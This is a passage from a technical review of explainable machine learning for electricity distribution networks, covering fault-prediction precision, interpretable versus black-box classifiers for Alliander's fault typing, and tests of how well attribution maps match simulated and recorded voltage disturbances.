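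With 80% detection and a 12% base rate, the claim holds only if the false-positive rate is below 5%. With a 0.6% base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.2%. The claim could also hold if the test period was unusually bad, but then 37% of its station-days would have had to fall shortly before an interruption, three times the share in the whole record. Strelzoff and colleagues could settle this with a table comparing the stated probabilities with the frequencies that followed, but they do not publish one. Until someone does, a planner should read 0.7 on the screen as a high score, not as a 70% risk.

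Reporting precision directly avoids most of this confusion, as long as the number of alarms is reported too. *Efficient Fault Prediction Solution Leveraging AI and Digitalized Infrastructure*, by Backstrom, Hovila and colleagues, describes a product from their companies, Eneryield and ABB, that predicts faults from the recordings of protection relays. They report that, at a risk threshold of 75%, every alarm at the pilot site was followed by a fault within seven days, and the alarms covered 64% of faults. They do not give the number of alarms. If there were only five, all correct, the true precision could be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence, compared with 94% if there were fifty.

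The POWERED III dashboard shows operators each substation's probability and event history, along with the importance of the model's features. Strelzoff and colleagues report that variations in voltage, power factor and reactive power rank highest, and that the 7- and 14-day windows are the most informative. This ranking describes the model as a whole, so it is the same for a correct alarm as for a false one and cannot help a planner tell them apart, even though an engineer would find it sensible.

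An explanation of an individual alarm might help planners identify false alarms. If it let them discard half the false alarms without losing any correct ones, precision would rise from 35% to 52%, or from 2.4% to 4.6% at the lower base rate. In the inspection example, that improvement would not make the model worth using if the lower base rate is correct. The relay product shows which recordings and features led to each warning, so an analyst can check this information. Backstrom and colleagues do not report whether anyone at the pilot site overruled a warning after doing so.

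## Choosing between a model that can be read directly and a later explanation

If a model consists of five short rules, an operator can read what it did, and nobody has to test whether a separate explanation is faithful to the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use directly interpretable models instead of adding explanations to black boxes, which are models that are either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

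### Rudin's argument

A simplified explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, the DSO could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the operator doesn't know which cases those are. This is a good objection to LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler formula. It is a weaker objection to occlusion, because an occlusion score correctly measures how far the output fell when a cycle was blanked, even if that fall is hard to interpret.

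Occlusion maps show which part of the input mattered but not how the model used it. Rudin prints two attention maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Similarly, an occlusion map that highlights cycle 4 might accompany either "sag" or "interruption". An analyst can check by comparing it with the map for the second most likely class.

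Readable models also make it easier to allow for facts that are missing from the data. A dispatcher may know that a contractor is digging beside a cable. If the risk score is a sum of points for cable age, past faults and rainfall, the dispatcher can see that it leaves out digging and treat the risk as higher. With a black box, some correlated input may already reflect the digging, and the dispatcher could easily count it twice.

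These advantages would count for less if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls that trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables, and some of the evidence comes from electricity. In a project to predict failures on New York City's grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions significantly by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. Its most accurate models were sparse, with few inputs. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Huang and Ierome, 2012) presents the general process as a way to produce models that power companies can use directly to prioritise repairs. Linear and neural models also scored nearly the same on data from an Arctic feeder.

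Rudin gives a reason to expect such results elsewhere. When data are limited, many different models fit about equally well, and the more of these models there are, the more likely it is that people can read at least one of them. This is a conjecture for any particular dataset, and the DSO can test it only by trying to build a readable model.

### Waveforms and long lists of inputs

A directly readable model is much harder to build for voltage recordings than for the New York data, which were tables of cables, inspections and past trouble. A linear model of 640 raw samples has 640 weights, and an engineer can learn nothing from the weight on sample 212, since a sag can begin anywhere in the recording. Rudin concedes a similar point about images, for which a short list of pixels makes no sense, and suggests networks that compare parts of a new image with stored examples. Rudin reports that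 these have been about as accurate on images as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train. A version for voltage might match cycles 4 and 5 to a particular recorded sag, but an engineer would still have to guess which similarity the match was based on.

The other option is to calculate a few meaningful quantities from the waveform and give the model only those. This can remove some false clues. For example, a model that receives only the height of each cycle cannot learn to detect a faint recorder click unless the click changes the height. However, the model also cannot learn from any useful information that the engineers left out.

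Simple models stop being simple when they grow. Rudin cites the old finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, give or take two, and notes that common methods may build trees with 200 conditions where five would do as well. The remedy is to penalise size during training:

$$\min_{f}\ \big[\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ misclassifies}\big]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

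With $\lambda=0.01$, a rule stays in the model only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best small model is computationally hard, and choosing its inputs takes expert time. Rudin thinks avoiding a flawed model in a high-stakes decision justifies both. That is plausible when a dispatcher is about to close a breaker, but less so for a monthly count of voltage sags.

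### The Alliander fault classifier

The classifier that Georgiou built at Delft for Alliander in 2022 was an attempt at a compromise, with readable inputs and a more complicated model behind them. Its task was to decide how many phases a fault involved. Georgiou described the fault with symmetrical components, which split three unequal phase currents into three balanced parts:

$$I_0=\tfrac13(I_a+I_b+I_c),\quad I_1=\tfrac13(I_a+aI_b+a^2I_c),\quad I_2=\tfrac13(I_a+a^2I_b+aI_c)$$

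Here $a$ is a rotation of 120°. The positive-sequence part $I_1$ rotates in the normal direction of a healthy grid, the negative-sequence part $I_2$ rotates the other way, and the zero-sequence part $I_0$ is the same in all three phases. If only phase A carries current, each part equals a third of that current, so $I_0/I_1$ and $I_2/I_1$ are both 1. The voltages $U$ split in the same way.

| Fault type | Formula for the location | $I_0/I_1$ | $I_2/I_1$ | $U_0/U_1$ | $U_2/U_1$ |
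|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-phase | $\lvert 2Z_1+Z_0\rvert=\lvert (U_1+U_2+U_0)/I_2\rvert$ | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 |
| Two-phase | $X_1=\mathrm{Im}\,[(U_1-U_2)/(I_1-I_2)]$ | about 0 | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Three-phase | $X_1=\mathrm{Im}\,[U_1/I_1]$ | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The formulas give the loop impedance $Z$, or its reactive part $X$, between the substation and the fault. Alliander compares the result with a computer model of the network to locate the fault. A wrong fault type can shift the calculated location by kilometres. Take a two-phase fault 4 km away on a cable with 0.1 ohms of reactance per kilometre, so the correct reactance is 0.4 ohms. If the classifier labels it three-phase, the software calculates $U_1/I_1$. In the textbook case without load, this equals twice the cable's reactance plus the reactance of the supply behind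 the substation. With 0.2 ohms for the supply, the result is 1.0 ohm, and the crew drives to a point 10 km away. The error can be smaller for real faults. Georgiou reports that one two-phase fault labelled three-phase still gave a value very close to the real one.

Georgiou obtained these components with the short-time Fourier transform, which takes one cycle of the recording at a time (80 samples) and finds the magnitude and angle of its 50 Hz wave. Archana Ranganathan's earlier Delft thesis, *Automatic Identification of Fault Types in the Distribution Network using Supervised Learning* (2021), used wavelets. Wavelets follow brief transients better, but Georgiou found their coefficients harder to explain because they do not correspond to a precise frequency, voltage or current.

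Georgiou then compared three sets of inputs on faults with clean waveforms. Separate inputs for each phase gave the best F1 score, 0.984, but someone would have had to label the faulted phase in every old recording. Georgiou chose symmetrical components, which scored 0.980, partly because Alliander's engineers already used them. Using these readable inputs therefore lowered the F1 score by only 0.004.

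For the model itself, Georgiou wanted something between a decision tree, which people can read, and a neural network. The choice fell on a support vector machine (SVM), which draws the boundary between classes so as to leave the widest possible margin. In the version used, the score of a new fault $x$ for a class is

$$s(x)=b+\sum_k c_k\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_k\rVert^2}$$

where the $x_k$ are recorded faults from the training data and the $c_k$ and $b$ are learned numbers. In effect past faults vote, and those most similar to the new one count most.

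### Whether readable inputs make a readable classifier

An analyst who sees $I_2/I_1=0.98$ and $I_0/I_1=0.03$ can tell from the table that the fault is two-phase. If the classifier gives the same label, the analyst has good reason to accept it. This checks the label against physics but doesn't show how the SVM reached it. The SVM's formula has no readable weight for $I_2/I_1$, and the effect of changing that ratio depends on the other six inputs in the final model. Georgiou uses the term "grey-box" for this combination of readable inputs and an unreadable classifier.

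This still lets the operator catch some wrong labels without any explanation method. The table also suggests a classifier that needs no explanation. It would label a fault three-phase if $I_2/I_1$ is below 0.5. Otherwise, it would label the fault single-phase if $I_0/I_1$ is above 0.5 and two-phase if it is not. Real faults are less clear-cut than the table, and nobody knows how accurate these two rules would be on Alliander's recordings. Georgiou ruled out decision trees because the literature describes them as less accurate, and reports no attempt to train one. Rudin objects to ruling out models in this way.

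Alliander's existing algorithm was a readable set of thresholds. For example, it labelled a fault three-phase if $I_2$ was at most a tenth of $I_1$ and the impedance and reactance were low enough. On faults with clean waveforms it scored 0.986, slightly better than the SVM.

Its weakness was the stability rules, which withhold a location when the waveform is too irregular. Georgiou replaced them with two measurements per cycle. One is the typical difference between the recorded wave and a fitted 50 Hz sine, which may be at most 0.3 of the sine's peak for current and 0.4 for voltage. The other uses a filter that removes short spikes by replacing each sample with the median of the seven samples around it. The strength of the 50 Hz component after filtering, divided by its strength before, must be between 0.94 and 1.01 for current and between 0.95 and 1.02 for voltage. The new rules need only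 one stable cycle to calculate a location, while the old ones required two in a row.

These rules are fully readable, and a reader can find a weakness in them with simple arithmetic. Georgiou illustrates the second measurement with a spiky cycle of current that should count as unstable. Filtering lowers the cycle's 50 Hz component from 633 to 607 amperes, a ratio of about 0.96, which passes the final rule. Only the first measurement could still reject the cycle.

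### What the Alliander results show

The complete scheme scored a higher F1 than the existing algorithm, 95.1% to 93.3%, but the way Georgiou assembled the test set makes this lead less clear. Georgiou took a random fifth of the ordinary faults and added 17 more, including eight that the existing algorithm was known to have misclassified and six that it had labelled unstable. The existing algorithm made all 12 of its errors on these additions and none on the other 149 faults, where the complete scheme made six. However, the comparison on those 149 faults favours the existing algorithm, because Georgiou treated its output as the true label wherever no expert had inspected the recording. Neither comparison shows which method would do better on Alliander's future faults.

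The four withheld faults that the new scheme recovered, all single-phase, are the better evidence, though four is a small sample. The scheme recovered them because of its new stability rules. Alliander could perhaps have had the same benefit without an SVM by keeping its thresholds for the fault type and changing only the stability rules. Georgiou does not report that combination.

Georgiou concluded that the scheme could potentially replace Alliander's. Nine months later, *Supervised Learning for Fault Classification Using Hybrid Training Datasets* (Ranganathan, Tindemans and Provoost, 2023) still described the older stability rules as "currently in use at Alliander" and did not mention the new classifier. This suggests that Alliander had not yet adopted Georgiou's method, although the paper presents the earlier wavelet model, so the remark may predate the paper's publication. It is unclear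 whether Alliander adopted the method later.

### Diagnosis without fault labels

Alliander had experts who could label at least some of its recordings, but many DSOs have no labels. *Automated fault analysis and diagnosis*, a 2019 paper on distribution networks, describes manual labelling as so slow that it keeps data-driven methods out of practical use. Without labels, nobody can train a model to name the type of fault, whether the model can be read directly or needs a later explanation.

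Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, use explanations to help an expert name unlabelled faults. In their study, a fault is a defective part inside the breaker, not a short circuit on the grid. They fixed three vibration sensors to a breaker in a laboratory, placed a microphone a metre away and recorded the breaker as it opened. They made 60 recordings of the healthy breaker and 280 with the spring too tight or too loose, the damper oil too thin, or a loose spring and thin oil together.

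The method works in three steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns from healthy recordings only. It reconstructs unfamiliar vibrations badly, so a reconstruction error more than three standard deviations above the healthy average counts as a fault.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the compressed recordings by similarity, without knowing what is wrong with any of them.
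3. A small classifier learns to reproduce the groups, and integrated gradients show which parts of a recording placed it in its group. The reference input is the average healthy recording. The expert sees a coarse grid of four frequency bands by five intervals of a tenth of a second.

The autoencoder detected 98.21% of the faulty recordings, all but five. The groups formed by the K-means algorithm matched the real conditions with an adjusted Rand index of 0.917, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Nearly all the mistakes were confusions between a loose spring alone and a loose spring with thin oil. K-means needs the number of groups to be set in advance. OPTICS, which doesn't, scored 0.802 because it largely merged those two conditions.

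For thin damper oil, the grid highlighted high-frequency vibration between 100 and 300 milliseconds, where the recording shows an extra burst. The grids for the two loose-spring conditions were similar, as they should be. To test faithfulness, Hsu and colleagues blanked up to 30% of each recording. Blanking the highest-scoring parts changed the classifier's output more than blanking random parts, so the scores carry some information about the classifier. But the classifier is a copy of the grouping, made so that there would be something to explain, so the test does not cover the grouping itself.

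Other limitations matter more for use in a substation. The experiment used a single breaker that carried no current. All 60 healthy recordings went into training or validation, so the false-alarm rate on new healthy recordings is unknown. The researchers also knew which part they had altered when they interpreted the grids, and they report no test in which an expert had to name the fault without knowing this. Hsu and colleagues also subtracted a healthy recording from each faulty one, and this simpler method showed much of what the grids highlighted. It would be useful to know whether experts diagnose faults any better with the grids than with the subtraction.

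Even so, a post-hoc explanation is easier to justify here than in Alliander's case. It gives the expert a part to inspect first, and the inspection shows whether that part is faulty. A misleading grid only wastes some time, unless someone declares the breaker healthy because of it.

### A procedure for choosing

Where labels exist, the DSO should build the readable model first, from a few quantities its engineers already use. If it already runs threshold rules, as Alliander did, those rules are the baseline. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never attempt an interpretable model, so a supplier may well have skipped this step. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, and a DSO can require this in its tender.

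The next step is to train the best black box available and compare its accuracy with that of the readable model. Rudin accepts black boxes as a way of finding out what accuracy is possible. The comparison needs field recordings made after the training data, with labels that neither model supplied. Simulated faults are not an adequate test. When Ranganathan and colleagues trained their SVM on simulated faults alone, it had an F1 of 84% on real ones. The F1 was 90% when they trained it on real faults and 95% when they used both kinds. The choice of training data made far more difference than the 1.8 points between Georgiou's scheme and the old algorithm.

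A difference in F1 means little until someone works out how it affects the operator's decision. If the readable model misplaces two-phase faults by 300 metres and the black box by 200, both are within the 500 metres that Alliander accepts, so the readable model is the better choice. For a planner, the black box may be better. In the earlier inspection example, acting on a correct alarm saved €20,000 on average. If the black box has a precision of 35% and the readable model 30%, with equally many alarms, the black box is worth an extra €1,000 per alarm. That is enough to pay for a serious test of its explanations at 200 alarms a year, but probably not at five.

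The DSO should accept a black box with a post-hoc explanation only if the gap matters in this sense, and the explanation then has to pass its own tests. The DSO should repeat the comparison when its recorders or network change. VSL, the Dutch metrology institute, which is developing a validation framework for grid analytics with European partners, reported in 2026 that verifying machine-learning models once is not enough in such changing conditions.

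## Checking an explanation against the physical disturbance

Physical agreement is the easiest criterion to measure, at least for simulated disturbances. A simulated voltage recording is a clean sine wave plus a disturbance generated by a formula, so subtracting the sine wave shows exactly which samples the disturbance changed. The test is quick enough to run on thousands of recordings. In most fields, nobody knows for certain which parts of the input an explanation should highlight. If a model recognises a dog in a photograph, someone has to outline the dog by hand to check the explanation, and a refused loan has nothing comparable to outline.

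### An early score for explanations

*Measuring explainability and trustworthiness of power quality disturbances classifiers using XAI* (Machlev, Perl and colleagues, 2022) defined what counts as a correct explanation of a disturbance and proposed an explainability score. Machlev, Perl and colleagues paired several classifiers with several explanation methods and scored each pair on validation data. They then applied the best pair for each type of disturbance to the test data, so sags and notches could have different classifiers and explanation methods. Chen and colleagues cite this work for the overlap measure described below and as evidence that occlusion can explain disturbance classifiers better than the alternatives.

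The procedure would be awkward to use in a control room, because the type of a new disturbance is unknown until some classifier has labelled it. A more serious problem is that selecting pairs by physical agreement can favour the wrong explanation method. If a faithful method is paired with the classifier that detects a recorder click instead of the sag, its maps highlight the click, so the pair scores badly and the procedure rightly drops it. But integrated gradients with a clean sine wave as the reference input highlights the sag whatever the classifier has learned, so that pair scores close to the maximum and may well be selected.

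Machlev, Perl and colleagues (2023) later proposed another method in *Explaining the decisions of power quality disturbance classifiers using latent space features*. A network compresses each recording into a few features. The method scores each feature by how much changing it alters the classifier's output, then converts these scores into scores for the original recording. They describe the results as easier to interpret than those of other recent methods, which is a claim about the explanations' plausibility and not about whether they match the physical disturbance.

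### The disturbance mask and two measures of agreement

Let $x[n]$ be sample $n$ of the recording and $x_0[n]$ the same sample of the clean sine wave. The disturbance mask marks every sample where the two differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$M[n]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x[n]-x_0[n]|>\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues generated their signals without noise, so they could set $\varepsilon$ to zero. With any noise, a tolerance of zero would mark almost every sample as disturbed.

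They then compare the mask with the attribution map $R$ in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy, or the mass score for short, is the share of the map's total that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{mass score}=\frac{\sum_{n:\,M[n]=1}R[n]}{\sum_{n}R[n]}$$

Intersection over union, or overlap, ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. If the mask $D$ contains $L$ samples, take the $L$ highest-scoring samples of the map as its guess $T$:

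$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|T\cap D|}{|T\cup D|}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. An overlap of 0.3 means that about 46% of the guessed samples are right. The overlap is lower than this share because every wrong guess counts twice, once as a false inclusion and once as an omission. If a share $s$ of the guessed samples is right, the overlap is $s/(2-s)$.

The two measures can rank maps in opposite orders. Suppose a sag fills cycles 4 to 7 of a ten-cycle recording. Map A gives 1.0 to cycles 4 and 7, where the sag begins and ends, 0.1 to cycles 5 and 6, 0.5 to the neighbouring cycles 3 and 8, and 0 to the rest. Its mass score is $2.2/3.2=0.69$. Its four highest cycles are 3, 4, 7 and 8, two of which are in the sag, so its overlap is $2/6=0.33$. Map B gives 0.6 to each cycle of the sag and 0.4 to each of the other six. Its mass score is lower than Map A's, at 0.50, but its overlap is 1.

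Map A might also be the more faithful of the two. A classifier can recognise a sag by its edges, or by the contrast with the healthy cycles around it, and a faithful map would then highlight samples outside the mask. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate the classifier and the explanation method, but does not by itself show that either is at fault. A perfect score is also possible without a classifier, since plotting $|x[n]-x_0[n]|$ gives a mass score of 1 and an overlap of 1.

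### Occlusion on fifteen disturbances

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed version of this test. They trained a convolutional network on 11,800 simulated recordings and tested it on 3,000 others, 200 for each of fifteen disturbance types. The network labelled 99.37% of the test recordings correctly. Chen and colleagues made an occlusion map for the true class of each recording, using the one-cycle window and zero reference described earlier.

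The published scores need a baseline, since even an uninformative map scores above zero. A map that weights all parts of the recording equally has a mass score equal to the share of the recording that the disturbance fills. For a sag lasting four cycles of a ten-cycle recording, that is 0.4. A map of random numbers has the same mass score on average, and an overlap of about 0.25 for this sag.

The table adds these baselines to the results for plain occlusion. They assume that sags, swells and interruptions last four cycles on average. The other lengths are the midpoints of Singh's ranges, with spikes as wide as notches and impulsive transients five samples long. (A spike in this set of classes recurs through the recording, as a notch does.)

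| Disturbance | Mass score | Mass score of a random map | Overlap | Overlap of a random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sag | 0.363 | 0.40 | 0.299 | 0.25 |
| Swell | 0.437 | 0.40 | 0.748 | 0.25 |
| Interruption | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.617 | 0.18 | 0.703 | 0.10 |
| Impulsive transient | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.235 | below 0.01 |
| Notch | 0.034 | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| Spike | 0.031 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
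| Eight types that fill the recording | 0.998 to 1.000 | about 1 | 0.997 to 0.999 | about 1 |

Occlusion clearly locates oscillatory transients. It also ranks the samples of a swell well above the healthy ones, although more than half of the map's total lies outside the swell. The sag result is disappointing, since a sag is the standard example for this kind of map. The mass score of 0.363 is higher than a map with equal weight on every sample would get only if the sags in the test lasted less than 3.63 cycles on average.

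The window limits how well occlusion can localize very short events. If a transient lasts five samples and the classifier depends on nothing else, every window that touches the transient receives a high score, and averaging the windows spreads that score over more than a hundred samples. The map peaks in the right place, but the transient holds only about $5/64$, or 8%, of the total. No classifier could get a much better mass score with this window. The measured 0.010 is still far below that limit, so the window only partly explains the low score. Notches and spikes recur every cycle, so a one-cycle window always covers at least part of one, and the map is nearly uniform over time.

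### The problem with the average

Averaged over the fifteen types, the mass score is 0.641 and the overlap 0.677. A reader might conclude that the maps are right about two-thirds of the time. But eight of the fifteen types include flicker or harmonics, which run through the whole recording. The mask then covers nearly everything, and a map cannot miss. The other seven types average 0.231:

$$\frac{8\times 0.999+7\times 0.231}{15}=0.641$$

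Even if every map for those seven types had missed completely, the average would have been 0.53.

The overlap scores for the eight long types contain almost no information either. If the mask covers 639 of the 640 samples, the worst possible map leaves out one disturbed sample instead of the healthy one and still has an overlap of $638/640=0.997$, which is the lowest that Chen and colleagues report for any of these types.

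Given the baselines in the table, a random map would average about 0.21 on the seven shorter types and 0.63 on all fifteen. If sags, swells and interruptions lasted five cycles on average instead of four, the random map's average on all fifteen would reach 0.65, above the published score. On this measure, plain occlusion did about as well as chance overall, because its large success on oscillatory transients was offset by its failure on interruptions. It did better on the overlap measure, scoring 0.311 on the seven types against roughly 0.13 for a random map.

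An explanation map can get a near-perfect score on a composite disturbance even if it mostly misses one of the components. Chen and colleagues took three versions of one network with different weights, all of which correctly labelled a recording "flicker and sag". One version's map highlighted mainly the sag, another's mainly the flicker, and the third's both, with less weight on the sag. Because the flicker fills the recording, all three maps would score close to 1, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to an analyst deciding whether a fault caused the sag. The simulation adds the two components separately, so researchers could give each its own mask and measure how much of the map falls on the sag. A supplier that quotes a high average score for composite disturbances should be able to provide that breakdown.

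### Why interruptions score so badly

Occlusion did worse than a random map on interruptions by both measures, unless the interruptions lasted barely longer than a cycle. Chen and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, the blanking problem described earlier. Setting an interruption to zero may change it less than setting a healthy stretch to zero, so the largest changes in the output may come from the healthy cycles, which the map then highlights.

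They did not test this explanation, but other results fit it. In an earlier version of their paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explanations in Power Quality Disturbance Classification*, the network was trained on noisy signals and plain occlusion had an overlap of 0.113 on interruptions, so the low score is probably not specific to one network. Interruptions combined with harmonics score 0.998 for mass, but only because the harmonics fill the mask.

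Replacing each window with a clean sine wave instead of zeros, the obvious remedy, ruins the test as it does for integrated gradients. Windows wholly outside the disturbance always score zero, so the map falls on or beside the disturbance whatever the classifier has learned. *A Bayesian Framework* presents the clean reference as an advantage of occlusion, because the method then comes close to detecting the disturbance. But a DSO already has ways to detect an interruption and wants to know what the classifier did.

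It is sensible to run occlusion with both references and compare the maps. If the highlighted region for an interruption moves from the healthy cycles to the interruption itself when the reference changes, the first map was probably an artefact of blanking. The second map is still not evidence that the classifier used the interruption. Establishing that requires a test on the classifier itself.

### Wrong labels with well-placed maps

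Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a badly placed map could alert an operator to a wrong label. They added random noise to 750 of the test signals and measured the label accuracy and the maps again, keeping the original masks. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the noise is only about 3% as large as the wave.

The mass scores come from a conservative variant of the occlusion map. Chen and colleagues made maps from 100 slightly altered copies of the network. For each moment in the signal, they kept a value near the bottom of the range across those maps, so a moment scores high only if nearly all the maps highlight it.

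| Noise level | Correct labels | Mass score, map for the predicted class | Mass score, map for the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 0.681 | 0.681 |
| 30 dB | 43.6% | 0.630 | 0.615 |
| 20 dB | 23.7% | 0.618 | 0.605 |
| 10 dB | 15.3% | 0.619 | 0.615 |

At 30 dB, more than half of the labels are wrong, but the average mass score has hardly changed. A DSO that monitored only this average would not notice that its classifier had failed. An operator also cannot assume that a label is right because the map highlights the disturbance, since a classifier can use the right part of the recording and still label a sag as an oscillatory transient.

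The long disturbances keep scoring close to 1 and hold the average up, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the table is not evidence that the maps themselves withstand noise. If the 750 signals were spread evenly over the fifteen types, the average score for the seven shorter types would have fallen by a third at 30 dB, from about 0.32 to 0.21. The maps did get worse for localised disturbances. For plain occlusion, Chen and colleagues report the overlap on five localised types separately, and it drops from 0.444 without noise to 0.160 at 10 dB.

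The fall in accuracy is also specific to this network, which was trained only on noise-free signals. The network in the earlier version of the paper, trained with noise between 20 and 50 dB, labelled 98.4% of its test signals correctly. Neither result shows whether the maps for the wrong labels were faithful. The most useful addition would be to compare the mass scores for right and wrong labels within each disturbance type. If the scores were similar, operators would know not to use the position of the map as a warning that a label is wrong.

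### Comparing occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM

A companion study, *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), avoids much of the averaging problem by giving separate averages for the seven disturbance types that do not fill the recording. The tests use a smaller network and 7,500 simulated recordings in five batches. Plain occlusion has an overlap of 0.651 on all fifteen types but 0.257 on those seven, and its mass score drops from 0.613 to 0.173.

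Training five networks from different random starts and averaging their occlusion maps raises the overlap on the seven types from 0.257 to 0.299. The gain appears in all five batches, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Swells improve from 0.618 to 0.773 and sags from 0.291 to 0.364, but interruptions fall from 0.112 to 0.105 and oscillatory transients from 0.654 to 0.601. The mass score falls to 0.147.

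The study also compares occlusion with LIME and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the patterns detected by a layer inside the network and weights each one by how strongly the output depends on it. For each of the three methods, the study uses the average map of the five networks.

| Overlap with the mask | Grad-CAM | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sag | 0.273 | 0.318 | 0.364 |
| Swell | 0.308 | 0.486 | 0.773 |
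| Interruption | 0.246 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.329 | 0.591 | 0.601 |
| Impulsive transient | 0.101 | 0.003 | 0.108 |
| Notch | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Average overlap, all seven types | 0.196 | 0.225 | 0.300 |
| Average mass score, all seven types | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

Occlusion has the best average overlap but by far the worst average mass score, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either occlusion or LIME as the method that agrees best with the physics, depending on the measure. Chen and colleagues recommend occlusion as the default for locating disturbances because it directly measures the effect of removing a stretch of the waveform. That is reasonable for swells, but Grad-CAM does better on interruptions. Because Grad-CAM blanks nothing, this result supports the suspicion about zeros. However, its score of 0.246 is only about what a random map would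 get on a four-cycle interruption.

Chen and colleagues also mapped where the five networks disagreed, relative to the average attribution. These disagreement maps had an overlap of 0.332 with interruptions, which was one of the better scores for that disturbance and three times that of the averaged occlusion map. Their overlap with sags was also higher, at 0.398 compared with 0.364. The networks apparently disagree most around the edges of these events. The researchers say that the maps describe disagreement and not relevance, but an operator who saw one without a label could easily mistake it for an explanation.

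When the researchers scaled the voltage up or down by 5%, an ordinary variation on a distribution network, the average overlap with the mask hardly changed on the seven types. But the highest-ranked samples before and after scaling overlapped by only about 0.5, so roughly a third of them had been replaced. This is another weakness of the scores, because a DSO could get the same physical agreement score in two acceptance tests from rather different maps. Noise at 30 dB had a larger effect on the overlap with the mask, lowering it by 0.095.

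Comparisons can also mislead when a method's score leaves out blank maps. In the study with the larger network, Chen and colleagues tried LIME on 150 recordings and obtained a mass score of 0.816, against 0.639 for occlusion. However, 86 of the LIME maps were zero throughout, and the 0.816 covers only the other 64. On those 64 recordings, occlusion scored 0.770, which was not statistically significantly different from LIME's score. For an operator, a blank map is a failure of the explanation method, so a test report should state how many maps were blank.

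### Recordings from a real network

All the scores so far come from simulated signals. To test whether the maps carry over to real signals, both studies use recordings of voltage sags from the University of Cádiz's electrical network. The researchers reduced the sampling rate from 20 kHz to 3.2 kHz, cut the recordings into ten-cycle windows, and ran them through neural networks trained only on simulated signals.

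Chen and colleagues show relevance maps for two of these sags, with one map per sag for each of two networks. Both networks label both recordings correctly, and all four maps are strongest on the sag, though one network's maps show visibly more relevance on the healthy cycles. In the companion study, Chen and colleagues chose windows with clear sags by hand and again show two. The averaged networks label both as sags, but also give one of the windows some probability of being an oscillatory transient.

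Nobody had marked where the sags in these recordings begin and end, so the researchers judged the maps by eye. The results are encouraging but weak evidence. They come from a few clear sags, where a map is most likely to look right, and a person who can already see the sag will tend to approve any map that covers it. The recordings contain no notches, transients or interruptions, so the maps could not be checked on real examples of these. The simulated scores also may not carry over to field recordings, because the larger network's uncertainty alone distinguished field recordings from simulated ones almost perfectly.

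A DSO could make masks for its own recordings by fitting a sine wave to the healthy cycles before the event, extending it across the recording and marking the samples that depart from it. The fit has to include the frequency. If the grid runs at 49.9 Hz and the engineer assumes 50 Hz, the two waves drift apart by about 7 degrees over ten cycles, and by then differ by up to 0.13 of the nominal peak. That is more than the depth of a 10% sag, so the mask will either include healthy cycles or miss shallow sags.

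The tolerance also leaves gaps in the mask. During a 40% sag, a tolerance of 0.05 excludes about 8% of the samples, those near the wave's zero crossings. It is simpler to mark the start and end of the event and count everything between them. Two analysts should do this separately for a few dozen events of each type, before either has seen an attribution map.

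## Checking an explanation against the model's actual behaviour

Suppose a classifier recognises sags by one meter's noise, much as the classifier in the earlier example relied on a recorder's click. The meter's electronics add a faint hiss to the last two cycles of every ten-cycle recording. A new recording from this meter has a real sag in cycles 5 and 6. The classifier labels the recording a sag with a probability of 0.95. The map on the engineer's screen highlights cycles 5 and 6, so the engineer has no reason to object.

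The engineer finds the mismatch by setting the highlighted cycles to zero and running the classifier again. The probability of a sag is still 0.93 with cycles 5 and 6 set to zero, but only 0.12 with cycles 9 and 10 set to zero instead. The table continues the experiment, setting two more cycles to zero at each step. One column follows the ranking of the map on the screen, and the other follows a map that ranks the hiss highest.

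| Cycles deleted so far | Map on the screen (5–6, 3–4, 7–8, 1–2, 9–10) | Map with the hiss first (9–10, 1–2, 7–8, 3–4, 5–6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The engineer can use the map on the screen to delete eight of the ten cycles, including the whole sag, and the classifier still returns "sag". The map therefore misrepresents how the classifier reached its result, even though it correctly shows what happened on the grid.

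### Deletion, insertion and monotonicity

The deletion score summarises such a column as the area under the curve. If the map divides the recording into $K$ blocks and $p_k$ is the probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring ones, then

$$\text{deletion score}=\frac1K\left(\frac{p_0+p_K}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}p_k\right)$$

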